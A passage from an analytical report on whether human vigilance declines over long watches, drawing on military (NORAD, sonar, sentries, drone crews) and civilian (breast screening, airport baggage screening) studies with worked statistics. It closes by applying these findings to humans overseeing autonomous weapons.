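sightings = hours flown × aircraft speed × effective search width × surfaced U-boats per unit of area

If a crew saw every surfaced U-boat within a distance R on either side, the effective search width would be 2R. In practice the width was smaller, and its ratio to 2R measured how efficiently crews searched.

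Suppose aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 knots over waters with one surfaced U-boat per 10,000 square nautical miles. Crews who saw everything within five nautical miles on each side would make 120 sightings. If they report only 48, their search width is four nautical miles instead of ten, and their efficiency is 40 percent.

The estimate of U-boat density came from radio direction-finding and other intelligence, and the Air Ministry thought it was probably accurate to within about 20 percent at times. In the example, an error of that size would put the true efficiency between 33 and 50 percent. The ratio also combines U-boats that the crew overlooked with boats that dived in time, so it cannot measure inattention alone.

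A decline over a flight should be easier to estimate than the crew's absolute efficiency. If the density is the same in the early and late hours, its true value cancels out of the comparison. Lancaster University's *Improving Sighting Efficiency* reports that crews performed steadily throughout a ten-hour flight. Some officials took this as a sign that crews maintained a high standard. The scientists thought the crews were bored and paying little attention the whole time, and suggested serving them better meals.

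A flat line fits both interpretations. To choose between them, analysts would need the overall level of detection, which they could in principle get from the efficiency ratio if they also knew how many U-boats had dived in time. Lancaster University cites no document and gives no figures for this result, so the result is better as an illustration than as evidence.

The decline could also have ended too early for the records to show it. If each lookout's detection rate fell from 77 to 60 percent in the first half-hour and then stayed there, it would average about 64 percent in the first hour and 60 percent in each of the other nine. A graph of the hourly averages would be almost flat.

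Crews may also have taken turns keeping watch. The scientists urged them to rotate duties, and Lancaster University lists more frequent changeovers among the first reforms. No one would then have had to keep watch for all of a ten-hour flight. This might help explain why these crews' performance seems not to have declined, while radar observers over the Bay of Biscay reportedly missed more blips as their patrols went on.

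### How many signals a test needs

Before treating a flat line as evidence against a decline, a reader should ask whether the study could have detected one. Suppose operators detect a share p₁ of signals early in the watch and p₂ late in it. For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level, the number of signals needed in each period is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

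The 7.84 combines the 5 percent level and the 80 percent chance.

| Fall in detections | Signals needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 85% to 80% | about 900 |
| 85% to 75% | about 247 |
| 77% to 60% | about 113 |
| 85% to 65% | about 70 |

With only 30 signals in each period, a study would have about a one in six chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 85 to 75 percent. Such a study would usually find no significant decline, even though operators were missing two-thirds more signals late in the watch. Reliably detecting the four-point difference in the patrol example would take about 2,000 U-boats in each period.

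A confidence interval shows the problem better than the words "not significant". If operators detect 42 of 50 signals early in the watch and 40 of 50 late, the measured fall is four percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a rise of 11 points to a fall of 19. A commander who read only "not significant" would not know that the data were compatible with a serious decline.

The formula assumes that the signals are independent. Signals seen by the same few operators are not independent, because one operator's performance may decline steeply and another's not at all. A study with 247 signals per period from three people therefore reveals little about a whole service.

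At one real signal a month, collecting the 494 signals needed to test for a fall in detection rate from 85 to 75 percent would take about 41 years. Researchers can instead use injected signals, which are artificial targets placed in a live display. They know when each target appeared, so they can count misses and measure delays. With four injected signals an hour, comparing the first and last hours of a watch would take about 62 watches.

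Measuring the overall detection rate takes fewer signals than measuring the decline. With a hundred injected signals, a service could estimate an 85 percent detection rate to within about seven percentage points, if the signals were independent. A service that cannot inject enough signals to test for a decline could therefore still find out whether its operators detect enough signals on average.

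### The NORAD operators

The best field evidence comes from North American Aerospace Defence (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace. NORAD's work at North Bay, Ontario, includes identifying every aircraft that enters Canadian airspace. Operators first spot each aircraft on a console that shows radar returns and signals from transponders, the devices that answer radar with an aircraft's identity. Pigeau, Angus, O'Neill and Mack (1995) report an experiment on this work in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*.

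See describes how researchers added simulated tracks, which looked exactly like genuine ones, to the live air picture and measured how long operators took to detect them during their normal work. Time on task had no overall effect, but performance declined on the midnight shift, from midnight to 7 a.m. Detection delays also depended on which geographic area an operator covered, so a result from one sector may not hold for another.

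Aghaei, Burns and Morita (2011), in *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators*, cite the experiment as evidence for rest breaks. SKYbrary's *Attention and Vigilance (OGHFA BN)* (2022), a briefing for aircrews, contains a graph that may come from the same work, but the briefing does not name the experiment, so the link to NORAD is only a guess. The graph plots how quickly air traffic controllers detected aircraft by time of day, time on task and schedule of work and rest. Alternating 20 minutes of work with 20 of rest led to faster detection than alternating 60 with 60, especially at night. Both schedules give the same total rest, so if the result is sound, a post could benefit from shorter spells at the console without more staff.

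Later writers describe the NORAD result in conflicting ways:

- Pigeau concludes that a decline can occur in a real task but is weaker than in laboratory studies.
- See calls the decline on the midnight shift "entirely consistent" with earlier research on simpler displays.
- Arrabito and colleagues list the experiment among those in which vigilance declined.
- *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* describes a radar study that is almost certainly this one, and reports that its 16 operators showed no decline.

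Each description is defensible, because there was no decline on average but there was one at night. But reading only one of them could mislead someone. Pigeau's own wording is the most useful because it covers both whether there was a decline and how large it was. See's description is too strong if "consistent" means that the laboratory predicts what happens at the console, because laboratory subjects usually get worse in daytime sessions too.

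Whether the decline is weaker than in the laboratory depends on which laboratory experiment it is compared with. The NORAD researchers measured delays in detecting tracks, which presumably stayed on the screen for some time. The familiar laboratory curves mostly show how often people missed faint or brief signals. In Adams's air-defence simulation, which also used lasting signals, people slowed by less than two seconds. The NORAD decline could therefore be much weaker than the one Mackworth found but no weaker than the one Adams found.

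The lack of an overall effect is also weak evidence that operators held steady outside the midnight shift. If the researchers compared the same 16 people early and late in a watch, they would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an average slowing only if it was about three-quarters of the standard deviation in slowing between operators. For example, if that standard deviation was four seconds, the average slowing would have had to be about three seconds.

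The method might also have kept operators more alert than usual. The injected tracks gave them more to find, and if they knew about the tracks, they also knew that somebody was scoring them. At Fort Bliss, visits from a superior improved detection more than anything else the researchers tried. SKYbrary describes a related experiment in which people who thought a vigilance test was part of a recruitment process did much better than people who thought it was laboratory research. But the operators already had a steady supply of real aircraft to detect, so the extra tracks may have changed little.

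The decline on the midnight shift could partly reflect sleepiness. Someone on duty at 5 a.m. has been at work longer than at 1 a.m., but is also closer to the low point of the body's daily rhythm. In an experiment on sleep loss that SKYbrary attributes to Åkerstedt, twelve people did a 34-minute visual vigilance test every three hours while staying awake for 64 hours. After 24 hours without sleep, they did worse than when rested, even at the start of the test. A commander who wants to improve a night watch may gain as much from protecting operators' daytime sleep as from shortening their spells at the screen.

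The NORAD task also differs from a quiet military post because every aircraft is a signal, so operators detect things throughout their shifts. The experiment is good evidence about busy surveillance, but it gives little reason to expect performance to stay as stable when the screen is empty.

### Sonar watches with injected targets

Sonar work is closer to the quiet extreme, since operators look or listen for weak signals that seldom come and usually get no feedback on their performance. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection and performance feedback*, tested whether artificial targets and feedback would help. In four experiments, combining the two "markedly enhanced" detection, and the benefit generally grew with time on watch. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced sonar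 system, confirmed the result.

These watches were simulated, and some were long. According to See, injecting targets during a four-hour watch shortened detection times even when there was only one an hour. In a longer experiment, people stood four-hour watches on four consecutive nights, with four signals an hour. Those with injected signals showed no decline, while a control group got worse between the first 15 minutes of the first hour and the first 15 minutes of the fourth.

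The control group's result is important because it shows a decline on a task much closer to a military watch than Mackworth's clock was. But it does not show whether the group got worse within half an hour, as laboratory subjects do, or slowly over the whole night.

Operators who received injected signals improved in all the ways discussed earlier. Their criterion became less strict, and their detection efficiency rose, which suggests better sensitivity. They also spent more time looking at the search display, which should reduce lapses. They raised somewhat more false alarms but quickly recognised most of them as mistakes.

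Signal detection theory would predict a change in criterion. Suppose an operator judges 600 traces an hour with a d′ of 2.5, meets one real target in 1,000 hours, and treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. With the best criterion, he would report fewer than one real target in a thousand. If injection adds one target an hour that he cannot tell from a real one and considers equally important, he would report about 35 percent of real targets, with roughly one false alarm an hour. With four injected targets an hour, he would report about 57 percent, with six false alarms an hour.

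Real operators do not behave exactly like this, but the direction of the effect is plausible. The effect cannot be the whole explanation, because Mackie and colleagues showed that the benefits were not simply due to the higher signal rate. Feedback probably contributed, since it shows operators what they have missed and when their standard is too strict.

Asking people to report sounds they are unsure about can have a similar effect without artificial targets. Arrabito and colleagues describe a 1967 experiment by Colquhoun in which people did a simulated sonar listening task over eight sessions. They detected substantially more targets in the four sessions where they reported anything that sounded like a target than in the four where they reported only targets they were certain about.

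Colquhoun's *Simultaneous Monitoring of a Number of Auditory Sonar Outputs* (1977) reports other watchkeeping studies, in which people monitored several sonar channels in long sessions. Where performance fell within a session, practice did not remove the decline over the 11 days of the studies. Unlike at NORAD, the declines had no simple relation to the time of day. The midnight effect may therefore depend on the task or on how people slept, and a planner should not assume that a daytime watch is safe.

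In *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, Gawron (2019) compares injecting false signals to crying wolf and warns that it can give an operator an inaccurate estimate of the system's status. But she also cites work on detecting traffic incidents in which a high rate of hits and false alarms improved operators' performance, so her evidence is mixed. The danger seems greatest where people act on a report immediately. A sonar operator who reports an injected target can learn within seconds that it was artificial, but at a console that controls weapons, somebody has to remove the artificial target before anyone fires at it or scrambles an aircraft to intercept it.

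Some signals are also hard to fake. In a 2012 experiment by Donald, described by See, 73 people watched 90 minutes of security video from an industrial plant, with artificial targets added. There were signs of better alertness, but no statistically significant benefit. A moving person doing something suspicious is much harder to insert convincingly than a dot on a radar screen. The same difficulty would arise with a drone's video feed, so injecting artificial signals is easiest where the real ones are simplest.

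### Sentries and drone crews

According to See, research on sentries began in the 1980s, mainly at the US Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. Active-duty soldiers took part in simulator sessions and in field studies with live ammunition. The simulator uses a modified real rifle that reproduces recoil and noise, and soldiers' scores on it predict their scores on a firing range. See finds that the results generally match those of traditional vigilance studies.

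See cites a 1989 argument by Johnson and McMenemy that Mackworth's task resembles sentry duty because scanning the ground for enemies draws on the same basic mechanisms as watching radar. This is a reason to expect sentries' vigilance to decline, but the argument rests on the similarity between the tasks, not on measurements at a real guard post.

The design of the sentry studies may also partly explain why they agree with the laboratory findings. Many use the same intervals between targets as Mackworth did. At his rate, a soldier on a six-hour watch would see about 144 targets, whereas a real sentry may see none for weeks. The soldiers and rifles in these studies are realistic, but the time between targets is not. The studies are therefore good evidence that soldiers' performance declines under laboratory timing, but weaker evidence of how well a sentry would detect the first intruder in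 a month.

Some studies use a separate test instead of scoring the watch itself. In a 2013 study that See describes, 30 ships' officers worked for eight days in a realistic bridge simulator, four hours on duty and eight off. They took a vigilance test at the beginning and end of every watch, and each time they responded more slowly and had more lapses at the end. The test shows they were less alert by then, but an officer who responds slowly to a test signal might still notice a ship on a collision course in time.

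Evidence on drone crews raises a similar problem. Researchers assessed crews of the American MQ-1 Predator drone who worked rotating shifts during sustained operations. Mood, cognitive performance and vigilance performance worsened during a shift, on every shift and rotation schedule. The declines tended to be greater on day and night shifts than on evening shifts, and when shifts rotated quickly. Crews also reported fatigue, emotional exhaustion, burnout and moderate to high boredom.

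Crews rated their own boredom and exhaustion, and earlier experiments gave reasons to be cautious about using such ratings to predict detection. The fall in vigilance performance is more direct evidence, but it does not measure how many people or vehicles crews missed on their screens. A shift also lasts for hours and includes many kinds of work, so a decline over a shift differs from the half-hour decline found in the laboratory. The findings are a strong reason to examine crews' schedules, but they are a weak basis for estimating how many targets crews miss.

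Researchers who mention military operators in a paper's title may not have tested any. Aghaei and colleagues wanted to help the operators of Canadian drones, so they tested whether a vibrating belt would keep people attentive. Each of the 98 participants sat alone in a quiet room at the University of Waterloo and watched or listened for changes in how long a signal lasted. Performance declined in every condition, a rest break helped, and the belt made no reliable difference. Because this was a laboratory experiment, it does not show how drone crews perform on duty.

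### Whether troublesome declines appear in the field

According to See, Jack Adams, who ran the Illinois air-defence experiments, was still a critic of laboratory research in 1987. Such critics can point out that researchers have found few troublesome declines in the field. The table sorts the military evidence by where it comes from.

| Evidence | Type | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Early radar report | Field | Worse after 30 minutes (submarines) or 45 minutes (aircraft) |
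| Wartime patrols | Field | Steady over ten hours |
| NORAD operators | Field, with injected tracks | Worse on the midnight shift, no overall effect |
| Sonar operators | Simulator | Worse without injected signals, no decline with four an hour |
| Sentries | Simulator and live fire | Similar to the laboratory, according to See |
| Predator crews | Field assessment, partly self-report | Worse mood, cognitive performance and vigilance over a shift |

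Only the first three rows concern detection on a live post. One shows a decline, one shows a decline at night, and one shows none. Few troublesome declines have therefore appeared in the field, but this is partly because so few people have looked. None of these studies is good evidence that any decline is too small to matter. The radar report is too vague, the patrol result has no published figures, and the NORAD experiment had only 16 operators.

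The same caution applies to See's opposite conclusion, that realistic studies agree with traditional ones. A small study can miss a difference between the field and the laboratory as easily as it can miss a decline.

Experience is another reason to expect smaller declines in the field. Gawron says that performance declines much more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, even though the novices seem more motivated. She attributes the explanation to a 1974 work, but the entry in her reference list that seems to correspond is a paper about questions in teaching texts. The claim may still be right, but it needs better support. Gawron adds that presenting fewer signals during training reduces the decline. See recommends the opposite for sentries, because people who train with frequent signals detect more of them afterwards. Both could be correct if frequent signals in training raise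 the starting level but make the later decline steeper. A service would then have to decide whether the level or the decline matters more.

Adams's doubts are most convincing for posts like NORAD's, where operators have plenty to detect and an aircraft stays on the screen long enough that a slow response does no harm. They are least convincing for sonar, where signals are weak and performance declined during simulated watches in the group that received no injected targets. No good field measurements support or contradict his doubts for posts where a real signal may come once a year.

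A military service can produce its own evidence. If ten operators each stood six or seven four-hour watches with four injected signals an hour, there would be enough signals to test whether detection fell from 85 percent in the first hour to 75 percent in the last, provided that the operators declined by similar amounts. Spreading the signals across the whole display would show whether operators neglect some areas, which See warns is likely where they have learned to expect nothing. Seeing more signals than usual would make the watch easier, so the results would describe the post accurately only if the service kept injecting signals after the test.

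## Using evidence from civilian professionals

A service with no figures for its own post can use figures from civilian professionals. Breast-screening readers, airport screeners and air traffic controllers are trained, look for rare signals and know that a miss can lead to a death. The planner has to decide which of these jobs resembles the post and how far its results apply to it.

Regulators have already applied laboratory vigilance findings to some civilian work. Rules for cervical screening in Britain call for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, write that the airport limit does not come from research on X-ray images. Citing an airport security expert, they believe it is based on vigilance experiments. Studies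 of these jobs therefore test whether the laboratory findings correctly predict performance at work.

### A million mammograms

In England, two readers separately examine each woman's breast X-rays, usually in batches of about 35 women. If readers become less accurate during a batch, two who follow the same order will both be least accurate on the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether reversing the order for one reader would find more cancers. Software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women, to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. About half of the 360 readers were radiologists, and most of the others were specially trained radiographers. All had to read at least 5,000 cases a year.

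Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they read in the same order. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points.

This comparison is a weak test of whether readers' performance declines. Suppose each reader finds 77 percent of cancers in the first half of a batch and 60 percent in the second, and they miss cancers independently. If they read in the same order, both miss 5.3 percent of cancers in the first half and 16 percent in the second, or 10.6 percent on average. If they read in opposite orders, both miss 0.23 × 0.40 = 9.2 percent throughout. Reversing the order would therefore catch another 1.4 percent of cancers. Since about 1 percent of the women had cancer, the detection rate would rise by only 0.015 percentage points, well inside the trial's interval.

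Following individual readers through their work gives better evidence. In the trial, a reader's chance of finding a cancer was almost the same on the 40th case as on the first. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, by which time the decline seen in laboratory studies is usually complete.

The same group's later analysis, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed readers for up to 200 women after their last break of at least 20 minutes. It used data on 1,069,566 women and counted cancers found within three years of screening, which allowed the researchers to identify misses. Detection did not reliably change. Readers recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on, with the rate falling from 4.66 percent at the start to 3.99 percent by the 40th woman and 3.24 percent by the 200th. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

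The researchers found a stricter criterion without a matching change in d′. They suggest that the stricter criterion reduced hits only slightly because British readers recall women with very slight signs of cancer, so tightening it a little mostly avoids recalling healthy women.

The evidence against a large decline is much stronger for the first half-hour than for later. The odds of finding a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 with every five further women, with a 95 percent interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 40 women, the odds would fall by about 2 percent, or about 5 percent at the low end of the interval. A fall from 77 to 60 percent would be a drop of 22 percent, so British readers clearly do not decline that much in half an hour. Over 200 women, the estimated fall is about 8 percent, with an interval from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. A reader who found 80 percent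 of cancers at the start might find only 63 percent by the end, and the result would still count as no significant decline.

An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists agrees quite well with the British study about detection. Over the first 100 cases, cancers found fell by 5 percent in the Norwegian study and by an estimated 4 percent or so in the British one. False alarms in the Norwegian study fell by 19 percent. The British researchers suspect that Norwegian radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later, which would distort the comparison. The British software recorded changes of order, and false alarms fell in the same way when readers went through a batch backwards.

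Breaks also seem to matter less for accuracy here than laboratory work would suggest. *Take a break* reports that a break during a two-hour session of reading three-dimensional breast X-rays reduced fatigue but did not significantly change accuracy. However, the readers were experienced, and there may have been too few cases to show a difference.

### Bags on a belt

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, and this rarity itself makes them more likely to miss one. Cain's *Vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which volunteers missed about 20 percent of weapons when half the bags contained one, but over 40 percent when only 2 percent did. Many airports therefore use software to insert prerecorded images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn immediately whether they found the weapon, and the software records every hit and miss.

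Buser and colleagues used these records at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to about 20. The screeners sat in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and had 20 seconds to judge each bag, but usually took under four. About one image in 45 contained an inserted weapon, so a screener saw one every six or seven minutes.

The two groups found nearly the same share of inserted weapons, 85.5 and 85.7 percent. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when screeners inspected images at a low or average rate, but it fell over time when the rate was high. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Above 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate dropped from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, so the miss rate more than doubled.

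The four-month study probably makes long sessions look better than they would under a fixed schedule. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so data from the last part of the hour come disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. Buser and colleagues also measured load by how many images a screener processed per minute. A screener who rushed would count as heavily loaded even if the queue was short, so some of the decline at high load may reflect haste.

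*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found a small decline even in ordinary sessions of up to about 20 minutes. It analysed 642,035 inserted weapons that 1,482 screeners had seen over two years. The hit rate fell as a session went on, and faster when the load was high. If a screener starts at 85 percent and the weapons come evenly through a 20-minute session, the published model implies a loss of about one percentage point. The study of 60-minute sessions analysed only 6,332 inserted weapons, too few to detect a change that small, so its lack of an overall decline is compatible with the larger study's result.

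Differences between screeners were far larger. Among those who worked the longer sessions, the standard deviation of the hit rate was 7 percentage points, so a fairly good screener found about 92 percent and a fairly poor one about 78. An airport would probably gain more by replacing or retraining its weakest screeners than by shortening everyone's sessions.

A stable hit rate on inserted images is a poor guide to how many real weapons screeners will find when somebody is trying to deceive them. In an undercover test in the United States, reported in 2017, screeners missed over 70 percent of mock knives, guns and explosives, though the test took place at different airports and testers may have hidden the weapons better than the software does.

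### Controllers and camera operators

Researchers who cannot score the job itself sometimes give workers a short separate test before and after it. Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 licensed controllers in *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, in work with EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The controllers took a three-minute test before a shift, during a break and after the shift. Something appeared on a screen every three seconds, and they pressed a button as quickly as possible. The study collected 471 usable tests.

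After the shift, the controllers responded more slowly, and more of their responses took longer than half a second. The researchers call these lapses, though a controller may respond slowly while still watching. Responses slower than one second, which were counted as misses, stayed rare and did not reliably increase. The researchers conclude that tired controllers respond more slowly to stay accurate.

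The controllers were slower even before their shift than 36 young adults who had been awake for 20 hours. The researchers interpret this as a sign of lasting fatigue. But the controllers averaged 42 years old and the comparison group 23, so age may explain some of the gap.

A shift lasts about eight hours, so comparing its start and end cannot show whether performance dropped in the first 30 minutes. The test also did not measure how many aircraft conflicts controllers overlooked, or whether they overlooked more the longer they sat at the console. The result is good evidence that controllers are less alert at the end of a shift, but weak evidence about what they miss during it. The same is true of the bridge-simulator study of ship's officers described earlier.

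Security-camera operators have done a test closer to their real work, watching the video from diamond-processing plants described earlier, and many lost concentration within the hour. To explain why mammogram readers' performance did not decline, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which experienced camera operators watching a test film were less prone to a decline. Experience may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

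### Pace or stakes

The people in these jobs all have strong reasons to try, but only some of them get worse at detecting signals. How the work reaches them explains more of this difference than motivation does.

| Work | What sets the pace | How long the signal stays | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in clinics | The reader | Until the reader moves on | Detection steady for 40 cases, fewer false alarms |
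| Baggage X-rays, low or average load | Partly the screener | Up to 20 seconds | Little or no fall in hits |
| Baggage X-rays, high load | Largely the queue | Up to 20 seconds | Hits fall |
| Security-camera film | The film | As long as the act lasts | Many operators lose concentration |
| Controllers' three-minute test | The computer | One second to respond | Slower responses, misses unchanged |

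A mammogram stays in view, like the lasting signals on a radar console, so a reader whose attention wanders loses only time, whereas somebody watching a film may never see what he missed. A person who controls the pace can also pause when he notices that he is drifting.

The baggage studies are the best test of whether pace or stakes explains the fall in detection. The screeners, the weapons and the consequences of a miss were the same at high and low loads, but detection fell over time mainly at high load. Stakes therefore cannot explain the difference, which probably came from hurry. Screeners sped up as sessions went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues explain this with Rubinstein's theory that people on long searches save effort by deciding faster and answering "nothing there" more often. Mammogram readers also sped up, by about a quarter, with no reliable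 loss of detection over the session. But they still spent almost a minute on each woman, whereas screeners spent under four seconds on each bag and had much less time to spare.

In Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, professional screeners inspected images for 60 minutes in a simulation. Their hit rate did not fall, although those who worked without breaks reported more distress. This suggests that pace helps maintain detection even when no passenger is at risk. In a longer laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, however, professional screeners worked four one-hour blocks, and both hits and false alarms were lower after the first hour.

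Evidence from radiology gives somewhat more support to the idea that stakes matter. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six laboratory studies in which 8 to 22 people read 27 to 100 images each. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* lists this among the experiments in which performance declined over time, unlike in clinics. Performance may have declined because the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. But the studies were also very small and included a much higher proportion of diseased images than a clinic would see, so stakes may not explain the difference.

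Immediate feedback is a poorer guide to which jobs show a decline in performance. Screeners learned within seconds whether they had caught an inserted weapon, but their performance still declined at high load. Mammogram readers learn about a missed cancer months or years later, if at all, and their performance held steady. Feedback may still improve overall performance, which these studies can't rule out because none compared the same work with and without it.

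The effects of controlling the pace and of having signals that persist are harder to separate, because the two usually occur together. The NORAD operators are a partial exception, since air traffic set their pace while tracks presumably stayed on the screen. They slowed only on the midnight shift. The clearest test would show professionals the same images at their own pace and at a fixed pace, with the same average time per image.

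### What a large effect size means

A recent review, *The dangers of occupational vigilance* (Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer, 2026), seems to conflict with the steady performance of the mammogram readers. It found twelve studies of vigilance at work, covering the military, healthcare, nuclear plants, air traffic control and aquatic safety, which includes lifeguarding. The review reports consistent declines within 5 to 15 minutes, with effect sizes "often η²ₚ > 0.7". This is partial eta squared, the measure that came up in the argument about motivation. It runs from 0 to 1, but even a value as high as 0.7 is a poor guide to how many detections people lost.

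Partial eta squared compares the average change over time with how unevenly people changed:

η²ₚ = variation due to time ÷ (variation due to time + leftover variation)

The leftover variation is what remains after accounting for each person's average and the average change over time. If everyone declines by nearly the same amount, the leftover variation is tiny and the ratio is close to 1, even if the decline is small.

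Here are two invented crews of four operators, with the percentage of signals each one detects at the start and end of a watch.

| Operator | Crew A, start | Crew A, end | Crew B, start | Crew B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 90 | 92 | 42 |
| 2 | 84 | 83 | 84 | 84 |
| 3 | 76 | 73 | 76 | 46 |
| 4 | 68 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Average | 80 | 78 | 80 | 60 |

Crew A loses two percentage points. The sum of squares due to time is 8 and the leftover is 1, so partial eta squared is 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89. Crew B loses 20 points, but two of its operators get much worse while the other two do not change. Its sum of squares due to time is 800 and the leftover is 900, so partial eta squared is only 0.47. A commander who used effect size to decide which crew to worry about would choose Crew A, even though Crew B's loss is ten times as large.

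The same problem appears in real data from the controllers. Partial eta squared was 0.69 for the rise in their sleepiness ratings over the shift, close to the values in the review, but 0.345 for their average response time. Misses did not reliably change. The published statistics imply that only 14 of the 17 controllers contributed to these results, which makes the values imprecise.

A planner would therefore need each study's hit rates at the start and end of the watch before relying on the review's effect sizes. Sharpe and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence is narrow and relies heavily on laboratory simulations. This may partly explain why it agrees with laboratory findings, since many of the studies share the laboratory's fixed pace and lack of consequences. The review is good evidence that trained people decline in simulations of their work, but it cannot show that they decline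 as fast on duty.

The warning may apply especially well to lifeguards. Swimmers set the pace, and a lifeguard cannot pause the scene to look again. Someone in trouble may stay visible, but noticing them late can be as bad as missing them. By the sorting above, lifeguards' performance should decline more than that of mammogram readers, and the review's general finding is consistent with that. But that finding pools five kinds of work, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

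### Choosing which job to borrow from

An analyst who studies stored satellite images at his own pace works much like a mammogram reader. His commander can reasonably expect little decline in the first half-hour and has no strong reason to impose a break every 20 minutes. A crew monitoring live traffic at a console is closer to the airport screeners, whose figures suggest a loss of about one percentage point in 20 minutes at ordinary loads, and perhaps seven points in 30 minutes when items arrive too fast. Someone watching a live drone feed is closer to the security-camera operators, for whom the available figures describe concentration rather than detection.

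These numbers come from jobs in which signals are fairly frequent. A mammogram reader meets a cancer every hour or two, and an airport screener sees an inserted weapon every few minutes. The results therefore cannot be used to predict the performance of a sentry who may see no intruder for weeks, even if he can search at his own pace. An enemy also tries to hide, unlike a cancer, and the undercover airport test suggests how much that could lower the overall level of detection.

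The hours studied also limit the comparison. Buser and colleagues analysed sessions between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., and Latscha and colleagues left out sessions between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m. because few passengers travel then. The airport data are therefore thinnest for the midnight shift, when the NORAD operators slowed.

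## Judging the oversight of a weapon that chooses its own targets

A person on the loop looks for mistakes by a weapon that is usually right, whereas mammogram readers, baggage screeners and sentries look for tumors, banned items and intruders. The seventh step is to work out what this overseer would have to detect, whether the display shows it, and how much time the overseer would have to act.

### What counts as a signal

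The signal, a mistaken engagement, can arise in several ways. The software may label a friendly aircraft as a missile, so that the aircraft appears on the console with the same symbol as a real missile. It may identify an enemy vehicle correctly just before civilians walk up to it. It may also ignore a real threat, and the overseer then has to notice that the weapon has not responded.

In a laboratory vigilance task, an observer who has been alerted can see the signal clearly. A planner can test whether an alerted operator could also see a weapon's mistakes by showing a rested expert the recorded display, telling him that one of the engagements may be wrong, and giving him unlimited time. If the expert can't find the mistake, the problem isn't vigilance, and shorter shifts won't solve it.

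If the overseer cannot tell mistaken attacks from justified ones, his d′ in signal detection theory is zero, and his hit rate equals his false alarm rate wherever he sets his criterion. If he stops 30 percent of mistaken attacks, he also stops 30 percent of justified ones, which is no better than stopping attacks at random.

A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes how this could happen in targeting. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and chooses the wrong one because he gives too much weight to the system's recommendation. If the software instead filters the targets and shows only the "best" one, the commander never sees the alternatives. The commentary has no data, but the check with the rested expert would reveal such a fault, because the expert would have nothing to compare the target with.

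### Four links in a chain

To prevent a mistaken attack, the overseer has to notice the engagement, understand that it is wrong, decide to stop it, and act in time. Vigilance experiments mostly concern the first of these steps.

| Link | What the overseer does | What vigilance experiments measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that an engagement has begun | Hits and response times |
| Understand | Works out that the target is wrong | Very little, because subjects know in advance what a signal looks like |
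| Decide | Overrules a system that is usually right | The criterion, but usually with no machine to overrule |
| Intervene | Gives the order before it is too late | Only whether a key press beats a deadline |

A planner can calculate the share of mistaken attacks an overseer will prevent by multiplying the success rate of each step, if each rate is estimated only among the cases that passed the step before. Suppose an overseer notices 77 percent of mistaken attacks, understands 60 percent of those, decides to stop 90 percent of the ones he understands, and acts in time on 80 percent of those. He prevents 33 percent of the mistaken attacks. If noticing falls to 60 percent during the watch, he prevents 26 percent.

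Removing the whole decline would therefore recover seven percentage points. A display that raised understanding from 60 to 90 percent would gain 13 points, even if the overseer still noticed only 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of the vigilance decrement is not enough to identify the weakest step.

All four links also share the same limited time. In the FAA simulation with 16 aircraft, students took an average of 7.6 seconds to find an obviously wrong altitude. An overseer who took that long and had 20 seconds before the weapon fired would have about 12 seconds left for everything else.

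### Watching a machine that usually works

Raja Parasuraman, whose experiments on event rate came up earlier, also studied how well people catch the failures of automatic systems. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a computer flight simulation run by 24 adults. They steered with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level while software monitored four gauges and corrected any malfunction it detected.

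There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see that a pointer had shifted and press a key. For half the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some and 9 of 16 for the others. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

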